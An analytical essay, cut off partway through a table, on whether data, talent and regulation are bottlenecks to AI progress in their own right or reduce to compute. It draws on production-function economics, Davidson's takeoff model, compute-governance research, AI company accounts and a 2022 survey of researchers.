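# Whether data, talent and regulation are independent bottlenecks in AI development or reduce to compute

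## What it means for one input to reduce to another

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need computing power, training data and skilled people, and they work under laws that affect all three. Computing power, or compute, means the chips that train, test and run AI models. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or money. Data means the text, images, recordings and practice tasks that models learn from. Talent means the researchers and engineers who can improve the models, and their know-how.

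Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some analysts therefore describe AI progress in terms of compute alone. They argue that a company with enough chips can generate data, attract researchers or run models that do researchers' work, and that a government can steer AI through the chips. Other analysts argue that data, talent and regulation have their own causes and limits. A third group describes a loop in which each input helps to produce the others.

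Data reduces to compute if anyone who knows the amount of compute can predict both the supply of data and its effects, so that a model of AI progress needs no separate term for data. Data can be necessary even if it reduces to compute. For example, a baker who always buys two eggs with each cup of flour needs the eggs, but an observer can predict the number of cakes from the flour alone.

### How developers make a frontier model

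The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, which can take a lot of human labour. In pretraining, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training turns the resulting base model into one that follows instructions. People write demonstrations and rate answers, and developers also train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding each success. This stage needs moderate compute and a lot of labour, although data generated by other models has begun to replace some of that labour. Developers then connect the model to filters, search tools and other software. They release it as a product such as ChatGPT or through a programming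 interface on which other companies build. After release, they update it based on how people use it.

A single model can draw on data from very different sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; OpenAI's own web crawler; private partners; and people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.4, generated some of the data, and experienced professionals created examples of office work. A shortage of chips would directly reduce the data that models generate. It would reduce the data from users only by limiting how much people could use the products, and it would hardly affect the pages already on the web.

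Developers run experiments before settling on a final version, and the experiments use most of the compute. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the main reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. About nine of those days went to post-training, where the team ran each stage several times with different settings because theory offered little guidance on which would work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million chip-hours for the whole family and attributes 82 percent of them to trials, failed runs and comparisons. The share was 68.5 percent in pretraining and above 90 percent in every stage of post-training.

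The same pattern holds at companies with very different budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) worked from financial disclosures and the estimated size of released models. They found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

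The word "compute" covers several inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that writers most often mean training compute and sometimes experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues add inference compute, which runs finished models, including models that help with research. An analyst who counts only the final training run leaves out perhaps four fifths of the chip time, and may then credit researchers' skill for a gain that came from thousands of experiments.

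The boundary between compute and data is also unclear. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data, which Morrison and colleagues report separately from the 8.34 million. The larger reasoning model also learned from its own attempts at checkable problems, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Generating this training material took 87 percent of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model.

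AI development depends on talent wherever someone has to make a choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing it, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. AI agents now do a growing share of the building and monitoring, while people still set priorities and judge which results to follow up. According to OpenAI, a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

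Law can apply at any stage. For data, OpenAI has signed a European code of practice under which it respects website owners' refusals to have their pages used for training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, describes a crawler that also respects these refusals where appropriate. For compute, American export controls had by 2023 stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. Rules on cross-border contracts affect the cost of hiring workers to label data.

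A rule can also change how chips are used without changing how many there are. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but about 85 percent of the lost allocation went to other models. The change would barely have shown in total compute, though this example covers only a single week and a company's own safety rule.

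### Pace, leadership and power

Arguments about compute often mix three questions: what limits the pace of progress, what explains who is ahead, and who holds power over development. An input can matter a lot for one and very little for another.

The pace question asks how much faster capabilities would improve if one input grew faster and the others did not. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, November 2026) describes an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. This is evidence against the simplest compute explanation, that bigger training runs set the pace. It is not evidence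 against compute in general, because AI that does research runs on inference compute and the experiments it starts also need chips.

Leadership depends on differences between developers. If every company can crawl the same public web and the web runs out of useful text, all of them slow down, but their ranking need not change. Know-how can change the ranking without much effect on the field as a whole, for example when one laboratory keeps a useful technique to itself for six months.

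Compute differs greatly between companies. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. That gap makes compute a strong candidate for explaining which companies lead, but owning chips is not enough to lead. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belonged to organisations that nobody would rank ahead of OpenAI.

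Power is the ability to withhold something that others need, or to set the terms on which they get it. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) traces the market power of Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the large cloud companies to the scarcity of advanced chips combined with a handful of firms' control over them. A firm can have this power without building the best models, and a leading developer can evidently depend on a rival's chips. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029, for compute from SpaceXAI, which develops competing models.

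### Four tests of reduction

Four tests help to decide whether data, talent or regulation reduces to compute.

One test of whether an input reduces to compute is whether more compute, or more money, yields more of the input at a stable rate. If each extra million chip-hours used to generate synthetic data kept improving models as much as the last million did, data would reduce to compute by this test. If the benefit shrank, or if each new expert cost more than the one before, the rate would depend on something besides compute. Money is a weaker test than compute because a company may pay for both chips and researchers from the same investors' funds, in which case both reduce to money without either reducing to the other.

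An input *tracks* compute if its supply follows compute over time and from one company to the next. Two inputs can rise together because a third factor, such as money, drives both, so the most informative cases are those in which compute changed and money did not. Export controls provide such cases because they cut a company's access to chips without reducing its funds.

One test of whether an input reduces to compute is whether whoever controls the compute also controls the input. An AI company fully controls the text that its own models generate. It has much less control over web data, because site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay out, and over user data, because users can refuse to let it train on their conversations. Researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor.

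An input is independent of compute if it has its own causes and its own time scale. A legislature may pass a law because of an election or a scandal that has nothing to do with the number of chips in the country. Training a researcher takes years, however quickly a company builds data centres. Independence also depends on the time horizon, since a company may be able to produce over a decade an input that it has to take as given this quarter. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute and data constant in their simpler models, to isolate the effect of better algorithms, and let revenue pay for more of both in a fuller model.

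The price and tracking tests matter mostly for questions about pace and leadership, and the control test for questions about power. Their results can conflict. Suppose a company can always buy more expert-written examples at the same price, but the experts all work through one agency that serves every developer. The examples then reduce to the company's budget in a forecast of progress, but not in an account of power, because the agency could refuse to sell.

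### Substitutes, complements and the production function

Economists use a production function to calculate how far more of one input makes up for a lack of another. It is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research. Write K for research compute, L for the labour of researchers and F for the research effort that results. Then

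F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and it is called constant because it is the same at every mix of inputs. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of σ.

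With equal weights (γ = 0.5), one unit of compute and one of labour give one unit of output. In this example, compute then rises tenfold while labour stays the same.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If compute (K) is 10 and labour (L) is 1, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. More compute can shrink the 0.05 towards zero, but the 0.5 stays the same while labour is fixed at 1, so output can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2.

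With an elasticity of 2, ρ equals 0.5 and the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². The same inputs give (1.58 + 0.5)², or about 4.3. The compute term is added to the labour term and grows without limit as compute increases, so output does too.

| Compute, with labour fixed at 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
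| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

Labour is a bottleneck in the first output column. A fixed group of researchers can plan and interpret only so many experiments, and beyond that limit extra chips sit idle or run experiments that nobody learns from. After the tenfold increase, another 1 percent of compute adds only 0.09 percent to output in this column, compared with 0.76 percent in the last column, because there compute does work that would otherwise have needed people.

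Whitfill and Wu use the formula in the other direction, to ask whether a large number of automated researchers would stall because they lacked chips for experiments. This happens if σ is below 1, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1. The value of σ also depends on how one defines the inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 across research tasks, which fits OpenAI's remark that one failed step can hold up the rest. Even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, compute can be a good substitute for labour within most of them.

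The ceiling of 2 assumes that labour stays fixed. Suppose instead that compute attracts researchers, so that a tenfold rise in chips increases their number by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). At an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises to 4.8 instead of 1.8, and the ceiling disappears. If labour grew in proportion to compute, output would rise tenfold whatever the elasticity. Complementary inputs can therefore still reduce to compute if their supply tracks it closely enough. Talent needs its own term in a forecast when compute is a poor substitute for researchers and the number of researchers also changes for reasons unrelated to compute. Proof that AI research needs both chips and people establishes only the first of these conditions.

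Law fits the formula less well. A cap on chips can be represented as a lower K, but a ban on a type of training data can't be represented because the formula has no term for data. A delay between the end of training and the release of a product changes neither K nor L. The formula also treats all researchers as alike. Whitfill and Wu list this simplification among the limits of their analysis, and it matters because AI companies compete hard for particular people.

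### Bottlenecks and sources of power

Whether an input is a bottleneck depends on technology and quantities, but the power it confers also depends on who owns it. The same formula shows how much the two can differ. If one firm controls all the compute and withholds it, output falls to zero at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to a quarter at an elasticity of 2, because researchers can still do some work without chips. A sole owner can therefore demand more for an input that is harder to replace.

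If the same compute is divided equally among ten independent suppliers and one refuses to sell, output drops by about 5 percent at either elasticity. Compute is as necessary as before, but none of the ten has much leverage. Text on the open web resembles this second case because it has so many owners that one refusal changes little, unless the owners organise or a court decides for all of them at once. The machines that make the most advanced chips resemble the first case. Vipra and Myers West report that one Dutch company, ASML, was the sole manufacturer of these machines in 2023.

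Governments can have power over an input they do not supply. The Dutch government does not build chipmaking machines, but by 2023 ASML, which does, needed the government's approval to repair certain machines already in Chinese factories.

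## The view that compute comes first

### Sutton's historical argument

The best-known argument for putting compute first is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Within a single project, the available compute hardly changes, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. A few years later, much more compute is available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

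Chess is Sutton's first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

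Go is the most useful of these cases for the question of data, because Go programs learned partly by self-play. A program that plays against itself generates its own training examples using only chips and the rules of the game, so in Go, data largely reduces to compute. But the rules also make it instant and easy to determine who won, and few tasks outside games have results that are so easy to check. Sutton also credits the success of deep learning in speech partly to "huge training sets", and recordings of speech come from people.

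Sutton argues against building researchers' knowledge into programs. He does not argue that researchers are dispensable, since somebody had to find the methods that scale. He also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so his lesson applies much more to the pace of progress over decades than to which company leads in a given year.

Cheaper chips also explain only a small part of the recent growth in compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the performance a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on larger clusters, so over this period compute itself depended heavily on how much investors would pay.

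### Davidson's compute-centric framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a forecasting model built around compute. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The model rests on the assumption that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Better algorithms then only reduce the amount needed. This lets Davidson measure all progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

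effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

"Software" here means the quality of the training algorithms, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible. Davidson acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It includes the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used about 300 times as much training compute, and comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans and other animals.

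How quickly effective compute grows depends on investment. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of operations per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If people did all the research, effective compute would roughly triple each year (half an order of magnitude), and growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more detailed simulation, also without automation, gives about 12 years.

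Automation shortens this considerably. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running more AIs raises output further, but only up to eight times the original level, because the tasks that people still do hold everything back. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most

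1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

The parameter ρ measures how well tasks substitute for one another, as in the production function above. Davidson's guess of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds and makes the exponent 3. Automating three quarters of tasks would then multiply output by between 4 and 64. With automation included, the best-guess scenario takes about five years. Across simulations that vary the assumptions, the median is about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

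In this model, compute gradually takes over the role of talent, because the AIs that do research run on chips. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimates that if human-level AI can't be trained by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models available then. Davidson also assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments can slow the search for better algorithms, however many AIs are working on it.

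Davidson's "compute-centric" model nevertheless attributes part of AI progress to research rather than compute. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break down the growth of effective compute over the preceding decade, which was about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude, cheaper chips 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. The contribution from algorithms is measured in units of compute, but in the model it comes from research, which is mostly human labour until it is automated.

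Davidson's model has terms for software and compute but none for data or for the environments in which models practise, an omission Davidson lists among its limitations. A forecast can leave data out if the supply of data keeps up with compute. Omitting it therefore assumes that data reduces to compute, so the model can't be used as evidence that it does.

### Compute as the most governable input

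Unlike Sutton and Davidson, who are concerned with the pace of progress, Sastry and colleagues focus on power over AI. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that governments that want to influence AI should pay particular attention to compute, because four properties make it easier to control than any other input to a model.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such clusters need permits, cooling and a large power connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Few companies supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, TSMC made most of the world's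 most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on ASML's machines.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
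| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can easily copy them once they are public. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Two companies cannot use the same chip at once, as they can with a data file. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties in free societies rightly limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about.

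For the same reason, Sastry and colleagues favour rules on development over rules on deployment alone. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but a single copy of the finished model runs on comparatively few chips. If someone stole the model or the developer published it, regulators would struggle to find every copy. Sastry and colleagues expect any system of regulation to include rules on deployment, but do not think those rules could prevent the most severe harms by themselves.

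These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements of how easily a government can control each input, not how much the input matters. A government might act on chips because ideas matter just as much but it cannot control them. For the policy to work, chips only have to be necessary and hard to replace, and Sastry and colleagues claim no more than this. They write that compute alone does not determine capabilities, and they note that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as earlier work had used. They also expect that regulators would have to keep revising any training-compute threshold as algorithms improve, and that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute.

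Detection has gaps too. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even when inspectors know where a data centre is, they can't tell from outside which models it trains. They need reports from the owner to find out, which raise privacy questions.

### A model with three basic inputs

The fullest version of the compute-first view combines arguments that different authors make separately. Its three basic inputs are compute, the deployment interface (the product or programming interface through which people use a model), and alignment methods, which turn human intentions and judgements into a training signal. On this view, data, research labour and the effects of regulation follow from these three.

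Data comes from three sources in this model. Developers generate some of it with existing AI models, which Denain and Wu count as an ordinary use of research compute. They collect more from users, as when OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations. The rest comes from models practicing tasks that a program or another model grades. Davidson's companion post points out that for some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it, which helps to generate training data. Developers also need alignment methods because someone has to specify what a good answer is. Sastry and colleagues describe people teaching models through demonstrations and feedback, as well as considerable investment in methods that need less of this human work.

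The research labour comes from AI run on inference compute. According to figures from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. However, lines of code are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

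The composite has no separate term for regulation, because each rule acts on one of the three basic inputs. A government can require companies to report large training runs, which is a rule about compute, or set conditions on release, which is a rule about the interface. It can also ask for evidence that a model is safe, which the developer has to produce with its alignment methods and tests. Sastry and colleagues partly support this last step, since they expect better measurements of what models can do to make better-targeted policies possible. But a forecaster would also need to know why a legislature passed a rule and how strict it is, and identifying the input it acts on does not explain either.

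The interface is the factor that most plausibly reduces to compute in turn, at least for a company with more customers than it can serve. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. For such a company, each additional chip allows more use of the product and brings more data from users who allow training on their conversations. More chips would not bring more data to a company that already has plenty of them but whose product is unpopular.

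Control over the interface is also incomplete, so competitors have obtained training data produced with compute that Anthropic paid for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained on Claude's answers.

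Alignment methods are harder still to derive from compute. If a researcher finds a better way to grade long legal arguments, the same chips yield more useful training data. That gain comes from talent, even if it is listed under alignment methods. A model with three basic inputs may well describe AI development better than one with compute alone, but adopting it means giving up the claim that everything follows from compute.

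### What AI companies spend

Supporters of the compute-first view can also point to company accounts. *Compute accounts for the majority of expenses of AI companies* (Emberson and Edelman, Epoch AI, 2026) breaks down spending at three developers. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
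|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

Compute accounted for about 70 percent of spending at Anthropic, 57 percent at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai. The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Anthropic's rest on press reports of its projections and do not separate pay from other non-compute costs, so the $2.9 billion total for those costs is an upper limit on what it spent on staff. The $6.8 billion estimate for Anthropic's compute was slightly low, since the prospectus gives $7.3 billion, according to thezvi.

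Denain and Wu's figures for research compute imply that final training runs took only about a tenth of this money at MiniMax and a fourteenth at Z.ai, although the periods do not match exactly. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works elsewhere, in which case final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. Without MiniMax's video models, final runs would make up about 12 percent of its research compute, roughly the same share as at Z.ai.

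Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. They have been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

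OpenAI's 2025 accounts are known only second-hand. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and $13.07 billion in revenue that year, and that close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

### From spending to importance

Does a large bill for compute show that compute matters most? Economic theory gives a partial yes. A company that can buy any amount of each input at a fixed price, and wants to keep its costs down, will buy compute and labour until the last dollar spent on either adds the same output. Under the production function for research compute K and labour L, compute's share of spending is then

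γK^ρ / [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ].

The same expression gives the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1 percent. If research followed the formula and compute took 70 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more compute would add about 0.7 percent to output, and 1 percent more labour would add 0.3 percent.

Compute's share of spending changes with the quantities of the two inputs, though, and the direction depends on the elasticity of substitution. The next table shows the share when the inputs have equal weights (γ = 0.5).

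| Units of compute per unit of labour | Elasticity 0.67 (Davidson's guess) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Compute takes 76 percent of the budget in two cases, for opposite reasons. At an elasticity of 0.67, compute is scarce and each unit is worth a lot, while at an elasticity of 2, it is abundant and does work that people would otherwise do. A larger weight γ would also raise the share. One year's accounts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the explanations have very different implications for what another tenfold increase in chips would achieve.

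Accounts from several years help only if the other costs stay comparable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives operating losses of $2.1 billion for the first half of 2025 and $693 million for the first half of 2026. Adding these to revenue yields total operating costs of about $3.3 billion and $17 billion. Compute's share fell from about 71 to 53 percent, even though spending on compute nearly quadrupled. If the inputs are complementary, the formula predicts a falling share when compute grows faster than labour. But Tom's Hardware also reports that sales and marketing costs, including fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, rose 16-fold, so much of the fall in compute's share probably has nothing to do with research.

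The theory also assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they like. Suppose a company uses ten units of compute and one unit of labour, and each unit costs the same. The company wants to hire more people at that wage but can't, perhaps because of visa rules. At Davidson's elasticity, 1 percent more compute would add only 0.24 percent to output, while 1 percent more labour would add 0.76 percent. Labour is therefore much the tighter bottleneck, even though compute makes up 91 percent of the company's spending.

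Data may be an input of this kind. Epoch AI's breakdown has no line for it. Developers have taken most web text without paying for it, and users who let a company train on their conversations often pay the company for the service. When a developer generates data with a model, the cost appears under research compute. The accounts would therefore look much the same whether data was plentiful or about to run out. Laws appear in them only through what companies spend to comply.

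Shortages are better evidence for this view than shares. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that demand in the third quarter exceeded the computing capacity the company had reserved 12 to 18 months earlier, and that it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with the large cloud companies investing nearly $700 billion in the year.

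Chips were in short supply even though Anthropic had the money for them. This supports the view that compute is a bottleneck in its own right over a year or so, and does so more directly than compute's share of spending could. But the demand for these chips came from customers. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them between customers and research, so outsiders can't tell how much research the shortage delayed.

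## The view that data, talent and regulation are separate inputs

### Owners, prices and lead times

In 2026 Anthropic had the money for more chips but could not get them fast enough. Analysts who treat the inputs as separate argue that data, researchers and legal permission can also be too slow to obtain, even for a company with the money. Different people control each input, charge different prices for it and take different amounts of time to supply more.

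Publishers, platforms and users hold much of the data. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, report that Reddit, Stack Exchange and Twitter have restricted free access to their content or begun charging AI developers for it, and that privacy law limits access to medical records. Even a rich developer can buy a licence only if the owner agrees to sell one.

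The supply of talent depends on universities and immigration law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI PhD recipients for *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent Pool*, and 77 percent of respondents ranked a strong university and research system first or second among the resources a country needs. Universities take years to expand. Admitting more skilled immigrants is quicker, but Micah Musser of CSET, writing in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023), warned that policies on talent can be "politically charged or slow to bear fruit". Governments can buy chips more easily. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *The AI innovation race*, suggests that politicians also like hardware because they can hold opening ceremonies for it.

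Unequal lead times can hold back research even when a company can afford everything it wants. Suppose a company sets out to get ten times as many chips and ten times as many researchers, starting on the same day. The chips arrive after 18 months, and the researchers finish their training after five years. In the production function above, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.8 times its old level when the chips arrive, then stays there for three and a half years before reaching ten times. One company can shorten the wait by hiring from its rivals, but this adds no researchers to the field, so a long lead time for talent slows overall progress more than it affects who leads.

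Legal permission can also take longer to get than money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled the finances of data centres and estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. By this estimate, a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a year sooner. Much of the delay comes from permits and queues for grid connections. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of late 2025, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins blame politics for part of the problem. They write that the Trump administration ordered faster permits for data centres but also gutted vital projects to build transmission lines.

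Nobody could have predicted a data centre's delay from the number of chips on order, although a supporter of the compute-first view can correctly describe the effect of the delay as a shortage of compute.

This argument works best over periods shorter than the lead times. Over ten years, high pay may draw more students into AI, and power shortages may push legislators to act.

### The AI triad

Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020) gave policymakers the standard list of separate inputs. It summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way. Buchanan's example was the language model GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They then designed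 a model with about 175 billion adjustable parameters and ran it on powerful computers for days.

Buchanan gave computing power more weight than the other two parts of the triad, data and algorithms. In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, also from 2020, Buchanan complained that policymakers talked about data and algorithms but neglected compute, which gave countries leverage over one another. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called computing power "the fulcrum" of international competition in AI. On questions of international power, Buchanan is therefore close to the compute-first camp. In their essay, Buchanan and Collins give more weight to other inputs. They write that further progress depends on energy, international talent and protection against espionage, all of which need the government's help.

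The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps Buchanan's list of compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three drivers of frontier progress. It estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, datasets 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Different growth rates do not prove that the inputs are separate. If every tenfold increase in compute came with a 3.7-fold increase in data, as the first two rates imply, an analyst could predict dataset size from compute.

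The triad is more useful for showing what a particular country lacks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) points out that countries without the infrastructure and rules to collect good data cannot develop technology suited to local conditions and stay dependent on foreign products. More chips would not solve that problem. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* takes the opposing side, comparing compute to oil and steel capacity, partly because the supply of compute is concentrated and can be controlled, as Sastry and colleagues also argue.

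Neither Buchanan's triad nor the safety report lists talent or regulation separately. Researchers are included only as the people who devise algorithms, so algorithms would remain an input even if AI models took over that work. Regulation affects all three inputs.

### The 2022 survey of researchers

The most direct evidence on what AI researchers lack comes from a survey that CSET ran in mid-2022. Musser and colleagues published the results in CSET's 2023 report, *The Main Resource Is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the methods more fully in *Resource Democratization*.

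CSET sampled researchers in the United States who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and US technical staff it found through LinkedIn data. The two lists held about 31,000 email addresses. Fewer than 2 percent of the people on them responded, giving 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

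Respondents described the project from the past five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. They also said what they would buy first if their current project's budget doubled, and how far they agreed that various factors had driven or would drive AI progress.

| Input | Very or extremely important to own best project | First purchase with a doubled budget | Strongly agree it drove the past decade | Strongly agree it will drive the next decade |
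|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 90% | 52% | 32% | 35% |
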